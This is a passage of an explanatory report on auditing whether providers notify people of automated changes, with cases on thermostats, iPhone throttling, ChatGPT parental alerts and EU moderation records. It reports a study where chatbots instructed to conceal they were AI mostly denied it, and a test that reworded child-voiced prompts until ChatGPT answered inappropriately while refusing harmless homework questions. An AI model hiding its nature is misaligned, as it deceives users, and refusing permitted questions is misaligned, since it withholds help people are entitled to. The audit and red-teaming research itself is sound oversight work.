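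Under ordinary instructions, most of the models disclosed that they were AI almost every time. Instructions to play a human character lowered the rate below 50 percent for most models, and instructions to hide that they were AI lowered it below 1.5 percent for all of them. Adding "Always disclose you are AI when asked" to the instructions to hide it still left the rate under 25 percent. The study included older models such as GPT-4o, so newer ones may do better.

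When a chatbot switches to a more cautious model, the provider's rule should require both a label marking the switch and a truthful answer if the user asks about it. That answer should come from the server's record of which model replied, because a model may have no reliable information about whether a switch took place. The provider should test whether the chatbot still answers truthfully during role-play and when instructed to conceal the switch.

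### When a provider follows the rule and people still lose out

A utility can send every required text and still fail to reach the person in the hot room. In the Xcel lockout, the message on the thermostat's screen reached Tony Talarico in his partner's home whether or not his name was on the account, but a text to the account holder might not have. Tenants whose landlord pays the bill and people who carry a second card on someone else's account can miss notices for the same reason. Whoever writes a rule should check whom each adjustment affects and whether that person would see the notice.

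Some notices reach the right person but give them nothing to act on, such as "We have optimised your comfort settings" or a warning about tonight's heat that arrives after the last bus to the cooling centre has left. Before approving an event notice, the provider should write down what it expects the person to do after reading it. If it expects nothing, a log or a summary will usually do. If the person is stuck in a harmful situation, the provider has to give them a way out, not just a better-worded notice.

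Providers may also use a notice to shift blame. After the lockout, Xcel pointed out that its programme was voluntary, according to Denver7, but that didn't help people in hot houses. Herrmann recommends that a system always make clear how people and the software share control and responsibility. A visibility rule should similarly name the person at the provider responsible for each kind of adjustment, and state that sending a notice doesn't transfer that responsibility. If an insulin pump's wearer sleeps through an alarm, the manufacturer should still have to find out whether the alarm was loud enough and whether unnecessary alarms had woken her on the previous six nights.

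## Auditing whether the rule is followed

Auditing a visibility rule requires records, and someone has to compare them with what happened. Similarly, if an insulin pump's wearer sleeps through an alarm, the manufacturer can find out what woke her on the previous six nights only if the pump kept a record.

### Four separate checks

An auditor should check four things separately: whether the provider logs its adjustments, whether it sends the notices its rule requires, whether people receive and understand them, and whether complaints change anything. A provider can do well on one and badly on the next. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a utility makes 1,000 thermostat adjustments large enough to require a text:

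| Stage | Adjustments |
|---|---|
| Large enough to require a text | 1,000 |
| In the log | 900 |
| Text sent on time | 890 |
| Someone in the home read it in time | 600 |
| That person understood how to cancel | 450 |

The utility can truthfully report that it sent texts for 99 percent of logged adjustments, yet fewer than half of all adjustments led to a notice that someone understood. Each failure also needs a different fix. The 100 missing entries may come from a component that nobody put on the list of adjustments. The 290 unread texts may have gone to wrong numbers or arrived at bad times, and the 150 misunderstood ones may have been badly worded.

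Auditors need to check complaint handling separately, because a household can understand a notice, complain that the adjustment was a mistake, and still get the same adjustment the following week.

### What the log should record

A useful log entry for a thermostat might look like this:

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Entry number and time written | 48213, 14 July, 5:00 p.m. |
| Home, as a code | H-7719 |
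| Software and version | Peak-demand program, version 3.2 |
| Trigger | Grid operator's request for 14 July |
| Setting before and after | 74°F, 79°F |
| Planned and actual end | 8 p.m., 6:12 p.m. |
| Visibility rule that applied | Text two hours before, rule version of 1 June |
| Exception and who approved it | None |
| Notices sent and delivered | Two texts at 2:58 p.m., one delivered |
| Override | Cancelled at the thermostat, 6:12 p.m. |
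| Complaint and outcome | None |

In *Record Sufficiency*, Brandes (2026) argues that a record must be true and should let a reader explain a decision, see its limits, reconstruct it and challenge it. Software can check very little of this, so a person has to read some of the entries. Brandes made 164 faulty versions of three invented records, each with a single defect. A standard format check caught every version with a required field missing and none of the others. It accepted a record in which the claim, the rule, the limits and the way to challenge the decision were all blank.

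The system should write each log entry when it makes the adjustment, since a reader can't tell an honest entry written later from an excuse. Brandes cites a survey of 100 practitioners in which some described colleagues changing the timing or content of records, or falsifying them. To make tampering easier to detect, a provider can send an outsider a daily "hash" of the log, a short code that changes if anyone edits an entry. The outsider can then check whether existing entries were changed later, but not whether the provider logged everything.

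### Record-keeping under the EU AI Act

The AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, the logs must cover events that help to identify risks or substantial modifications, monitor the system after it goes on sale, and monitor its operation. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) confirms that this duty, like the Act's other high-risk duties, now starts on 2 December 2027, or on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

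Article 12 lists minimum fields only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd. Those logs must include when each use started and ended, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result. For other systems, the provider has to work out the fields from the purposes of logging. Article 12 doesn't mention notices to affected people, so a log could comply with it and still not show whether a visibility rule was followed.

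*EU AI Act compliance audit log* (Whitenack, 2026) says companies must keep the logs for at least six months and the technical documentation for ten years. Six months can be too short. The public learned what Apple's 2017 update did eleven months after its release. In a similar case, a provider that kept its log for only the minimum period would have deleted the first entries before anyone knew to ask for them.

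### Who has to answer for the harm

Suppose that an elderly tenant collapses from the heat during the adjustment on 14 July. The log can show where to start asking:

| What the log shows | Who has to explain |
|---|---|
| The utility ordered 79°F but the software set 84°F | The software supplier |
| An official cut the notice from two hours to ten minutes | That official |
| The only text went to the landlord | Whoever registers phone numbers at the utility |
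| The tenant pressed Cancel and nothing happened | The thermostat's maker |

Several of these could be true at once, and a court may divide the responsibility. But without a log, each company can blame the others, and the tenant cannot prove them wrong.

If a provider can't produce an entry that its own rule required, it should have to prove that the adjustment didn't cause the harm. Otherwise, providers would benefit from keeping bad records.

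The provider also shouldn't be free to change its explanation. Brandes describes how American courts judge a government agency on the reasons it gave when it acted. The agency may later expand on those reasons, but it can't add new ones. A provider could adopt the same rule for its log. If the entry gives a power shortage as the reason for an adjustment, the utility can later say how severe the shortage was, but it can't claim after the collapse that it was testing the equipment.

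### Checking a random sample

Suppose an auditor picks 300 log entries at random, compares them with the phone company's records and finds no undisclosed adjustments (ones the provider didn't show even though the rule required it). If 1 percent of all entries were undisclosed adjustments, the chance of finding none in the sample would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9 percent, and at any higher rate the chance would be even lower. The auditor can therefore be 95 percent confident that less than 1 percent of all entries are undisclosed adjustments.

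This limit is approximately 3 divided by the number of entries checked. If the auditor finds one undisclosed adjustment among the 300, the limit rises to about 1.6 percent, and if she finds two, to about 2.1 percent.

The result can be misleading if few of the entries required a notice. In the summer thermostat programme described earlier, only 3 of every 60 adjustments required a text, so a random sample of 300 would contain about 15 of them. Even if the auditor found no failures among those 15, the true failure rate could still be as high as 18 percent. She should instead draw all 300 entries from the adjustments that required a text. She should also check every adjustment in the rarest and harshest categories, such as lockouts, because a sample could easily contain none.

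Even a perfect sample is no evidence about adjustments that never reached the log, since the auditor had no chance of picking them.

### Estimating what the log leaves out

To estimate the number of unlogged adjustments, the auditor needs a second source that doesn't depend on the log. Ecologists use the same method to estimate how many fish are in a lake. They mark the fish in one catch, then count how many fish in the next catch are marked.

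Suppose volunteers in a group of homes install their own temperature sensors, and the auditor uses the readings to detect thermostat adjustments. For those homes, the log contains 80 adjustments and the sensors detect 50, of which 40 are also in the log:

| | Sensors detected it | Sensors missed it |
|---|---|---|
| In the log | 40 | 40 |
| Not in the log | 10 | About 10 (estimated) |

The log contains 40 of the 50 adjustments that the sensors detected, or 80 percent. If the log's 80 entries are also 80 percent of all adjustments, the total is 80 ÷ 0.8, or 100. In general, the estimated total is the number in the first source times the number in the second, divided by the number in both, which here is 80 × 50 ÷ 40 = 100. With numbers this small, the true total could be anywhere from about 90 to 110 through chance alone.

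The estimate assumes that the two sources are independent, meaning that the sensors are just as likely to detect an adjustment whether or not it is in the log. This often fails because both sources tend to miss the same things. Suppose there were really 140 adjustments, and the sensors couldn't detect the small ones:

| | Actual number | In the log | Sensors detected | In both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
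| Large adjustments | 60 | 48 | 50 | 40 |
| Small adjustments | 80 | 32 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 140 | 80 | 50 | 40 |

The totals are the same as before, so the auditor would still estimate 100 and miss 40 adjustments. If she estimated each size separately, she would get the correct number of large ones (48 × 50 ÷ 40 = 60) and see that she had no basis for estimating the small ones.

The estimate can also be too high. If the second source is customer complaints, and people complain mostly about adjustments that the utility failed to log, the overlap will be too small. Mismatched clocks have the same effect. If the auditor misses 5 of the 40 matches because the times differ slightly, her estimate rises from 100 to 114.

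If the sensor readings are sound, the comparison has already found 10 adjustments missing from the log. The auditor can ask about those without assuming anything about independence.

### How benchmark scores exposed Apple's slowdown

Outsiders discovered Apple's 2017 slowdown of iPhones without seeing any of the company's records. John Poole runs the company behind Geekbench, an app that measures the speed of a phone's processor. He said in evidence to Canada's parliament that users began complaining of slow iPhones in September 2017 (Poole, 2018, *iPhone Performances and their Batteries*). His company couldn't find an obvious cause or reproduce the problem. In December, someone posted on Reddit that a new battery had made their phone fast again.

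Geekbench users upload their scores, so Poole could compare about 120,000 results from the iPhone 6s and iPhone 7 under different versions of iOS. Under iOS 10.2.0, the iPhone 6s scores formed one peak around the average. Under 10.2.1, that peak remained, but four smaller ones appeared at lower scores. The iPhone 7 showed no such change until iOS 11.2.0. In his original post (Geekbench, 2017), Poole argued that the change between versions was too abrupt for ageing batteries alone to explain. He concluded that Apple had altered the software, and Apple soon confirmed it.

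An average score for each version might have hidden this, because many phones still ran at normal speed. People who run speed tests aren't typical owners, and those with slow phones may be more likely to run one. But that wouldn't easily explain why the pattern appeared with one version of iOS on the iPhone 6s and a later version on the iPhone 7.

The scores couldn't show Apple's purpose. Poole got the likely explanation from a Reddit user, who suggested that Apple was preventing sudden shutdowns. He also predicted that without a notice, owners would blame the phone and replace it when they only needed a new battery.

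The penalties took much longer. The French inquiry that led to Apple's €25 million payment began in January 2018, after a campaign group complained, according to DW's *Apple fined €25 million for slowing iPhone software* (2020). The law firm Bird & Bird's *Apple’s software update branded as instance of unfair commercial practice* explains that the authorities objected to the missing information and found no grounds for treating the case as planned obsolescence.

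In November 2020, Apple agreed to pay $113 million to settle claims by 34 American attorneys general. It had also settled private lawsuits for up to $500 million. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Becerra Announces $113 Million Multistate Settlement Against Apple* (2020) lists the terms. Apple must maintain a web page about how it manages battery performance, show battery information in the phone's settings, train its staff, and notify owners when an update materially affects performance. According to the D.C. Attorney General, Apple must give this notice before owners install the update.

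By then, owners could already see the slowdown and turn it off on the battery screen that Apple added in iOS 11.3.

"Materially" is hard to test without a numerical threshold. But anyone with enough benchmark scores can repeat Poole's comparison for each new version of iOS. If the scores shift, they can check whether Apple told owners to expect the change.

### Testing ChatGPT's alerts to parents

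Outsiders can also test a notice by trying to trigger it. OpenAI lets a parent link an account to a child's ChatGPT account and sends alerts about some worrying conversations. In January 2026, Ersoz, Afroogh and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of OpenAI's Parental Control System*, tested these alerts as follows:

1. An AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, wrote opening messages in a child's voice for seven kinds of risk.
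2. Software sent the messages to OpenAI's model and kept rewording them until it got an inappropriate answer or had failed 15 times.
3. People typed selected messages into the ordinary ChatGPT website, using a child's account.
4. The researchers watched the linked parent's inbox and matched each alert to a conversation.
5. Another model judged whether ChatGPT's replies were suitable, and people checked some of its judgements.

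Conversations about physical harm produced alerts most often, and those about pornography and health produced some. Those about privacy violations, fraud, hate speech and malware produced none. In one test, a message about chemicals for a big firecracker led to an alert four minutes later. In another, the supposed child wanted to find out where someone lived and claimed to be planning a surprise party. ChatGPT gave partial guidance on public records, and the parent received no alert.

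ChatGPT also refused some harmless questions, including ones about anatomy homework and how to avoid getting hacked. Parents got no information about these refusals, so they couldn't tell that the controls were too strict.

The test doesn't show that OpenAI broke its rule. The researchers couldn't see how the alerts worked, and OpenAI may have deliberately left out the four categories. The missing alerts could also have come from a high threshold or undelivered email. A written rule that listed the categories would show whether each missing alert was a failure or a policy, and parents could then judge the policy.

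A category with no alerts in 30 conversations could still have a true alert rate of almost 10 percent. The researchers also hadn't checked the messages against the way real children write. The rewording favoured messages that avoided refusals, and those messages may also have been less likely to trigger alerts.

### Planted test cases

An auditor who can read the visibility rule can design a better test because she knows what each case should produce. For the thermostat rule, she could arrange adjustments of 3.5°F, 4.5°F and 6°F in test homes. The first should produce only a display message, and the other two should each produce a text two hours before the adjustment. Another case should repeat small changes until the total difference passes 4°F. The test should include cases like the 3.5°F one, which shouldn't produce a text, because otherwise a system that texted people about everything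 would pass.

The provider's staff shouldn't know which homes are tests. Some of the test homes should be ones likely to cause trouble, such as a rented home where the landlord holds the account.

An auditor can also check the log by planting cases. If she plants 50 adjustments and the log contains 40 of them, the log probably misses about a fifth of adjustments like those. Because she chose the cases herself, she doesn't have to worry that her source detects only large adjustments. But she can plant only the kinds of adjustment she knows about, so she still needs outside measurements to find the others.

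### Gaps in the EU's database

Online platforms that restrict a user's post in the EU send a copy of their statement of reasons, without personal data, to a public database. In *The DSA Transparency Database*, Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci (2023) examined all 353 million records that the eight largest social networks submitted in the database's first 100 days. Many records were inconsistent, and those from X had the most problems.

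*When Transparency Falls Short* (Tessa, Shahi and colleagues, 2026), a later audit, covered 1.58 billion records from the months around the 2024 European elections and found little improvement. On one day, TikTok submitted about 12,000 records of posts that it had supposedly restricted before they were published. These were only about 0.1 percent of its records that day, but a simple automatic check would have caught them. X reported that people made 99 percent of its decisions with no delay, which is hard to believe given that its main target was fake images and video.

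All eight networks filled in the required fields, but four never used the optional ones, which could have explained more. The average network gave "scope of platform service" as the reason in about 41 percent of its records, a category that covers everything from nudity to age limits. Specific labels can be much more informative. LinkedIn marked a surge of restricted comments in September 2024 as election-related, and this was the only surge the researchers could confidently link to the elections.

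In July 2025, the EU introduced standard templates for the platforms' separate summary reports so that outsiders could compare them with the platforms' records. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) compared the reports with 630 million records from the second half of that year. Every platform had problems with formatting, timeliness, consistency or completeness, and some gave contradictory information. The paper also compared user numbers with population figures and found that YouTube had reported 47 million monthly users in the Netherlands, which has about 18 million residents.

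Comparing a company's records with its summary can expose contradictions, but both may leave out the same restrictions. Tessa and colleagues note that platforms may omit actions by accident or on purpose. The database also can't show whether users received their statements, because its records don't identify the users.

Brandes found that the format fully answers only four of the ten questions he thinks a record should answer. For example, it has no field for how to challenge the decision, although the statement sent to the user must include this. He also examined one record from each of 25 platforms, using a language model to code them and checking its coding himself. In 18 of the records, the free text didn't explain why the post broke the rule.

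### Comprehension checks and complaints

A delivery receipt shows that a text reached a phone, but the recipient may not have read it. The auditor should contact a random sample of recipients within a day or two and ask what changed, why, for how long and how they could cancel it. People should answer in their own words, because people asked "Did you understand the message?" will usually say yes. For an important override, the auditor should ask them to show how they would use it.

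Some people would know the answers without the notice, so the auditor should also ask similar people who didn't get one. Suppose 60 percent of recipients know how to cancel, compared with 50 percent of the others. The notice then seems to have taught about one in five of those who didn't already know. The utility should rewrite the notice, even though most recipients know how to cancel.

The auditor can pick 20 complaints that the provider upheld and follow each one through the log. She should check whether the provider reversed the adjustment or compensated the person, how long this took, and whether the same mistake happened again. If the provider upholds 40 percent of complaints about one kind of adjustment, it should fix the software that makes those adjustments. Very few complaints may only mean that people didn't notice the adjustment or couldn't find the complaint form.

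People also need a way to appeal when the provider rejects a complaint. *The EU Digital Services Act* (2025) explains that the Act lets users complain to the platform and also take the dispute to an out-of-court body. An auditor could compare the decisions from both. If out-of-court bodies often overturn the platform's decisions, its internal complaint process isn't working.

### Access, privacy and cost

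An auditor needs to know the exact threshold to determine whether the rule required a notice. If the threshold is confidential, she can inspect it under a secrecy agreement and publish the failure rate without revealing it. She also needs a dated record of changes to it. Otherwise, a utility that forgot to send texts about a 5°F change could quietly raise the threshold to 6°F and appear to have followed its rule. For a chatbot's safeguard, she should be able to run her own messages through the classifier. Companies may not grant this access voluntarily. According to *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* (2025), platforms' responses are typically slow and vague.

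Logs can also harm the people they are supposed to protect. A thermostat log can reveal when a house is empty, and a chatbot log might reveal that someone wrote about suicide. The provider should use codes instead of names, store the key linking them separately, record the category of a message instead of its text where possible, and delete entries when the period for complaints ends. It should also record who reads the log. For comprehension checks, the auditor can choose which codes to contact and have the provider forward her questions to those people, who reply directly to her.

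The cost of auditing is modest for a large provider. If each entry takes ten minutes to check, a sample of 300 takes 50 hours. Lowering the limit from 1 percent to 0.1 percent requires about 3,000 entries and 500 hours, which is worth it for insulin pumps but probably not for screen dimming. Storage is also cheap, since a programme with 22,000 homes and 60 adjustments per home would produce 1.32 million entries in a summer, or less than a gigabyte at 500 bytes each. Outside sensors and interviews cost more, so a small company could use them once a year and check its log every month.

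### Auditors who depend on the provider

An auditor whom the provider chooses and pays has a reason to be lenient. The Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to undergo independent audits (*From Reports to Reality*, 2025), but the platforms pay for them. The same paper tested whether Instagram's data were consistent, which outside researchers can do without the company's funding.

A regulator or consumer group could choose the auditor for a fixed term and pay her from a fund that the provider contributes to. The auditor should draw the samples herself, and the provider shouldn't be able to edit or delay her report. The provider's employees can do the routine monthly checks, as long as they don't report to the manager whose adjustments they are checking.

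Even an independent auditor can do harm by measuring the wrong thing. If managers earn bonuses for sending more notices, they will send more, most of them useless. The EU's database contains billions of statements, but that number doesn't show whether users understood any of them. The auditor should report both the number of notices each person received and the share of people who understood a notice.

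Managers who have to keep the number of notices down may make adjustments just small enough to avoid triggering a notice. The auditor can look for this by plotting the sizes of the adjustments. If 400 fall between 3.9 and 4°F and only 10 between 4 and 4.1°F, someone may be designing them to stay under the threshold. The cluster could also have an innocent cause, because California's thermostat specification has a default increase of exactly 4°F. Comparing the sizes with those from before the rule took effect would help the auditor distinguish avoidance from a default setting.
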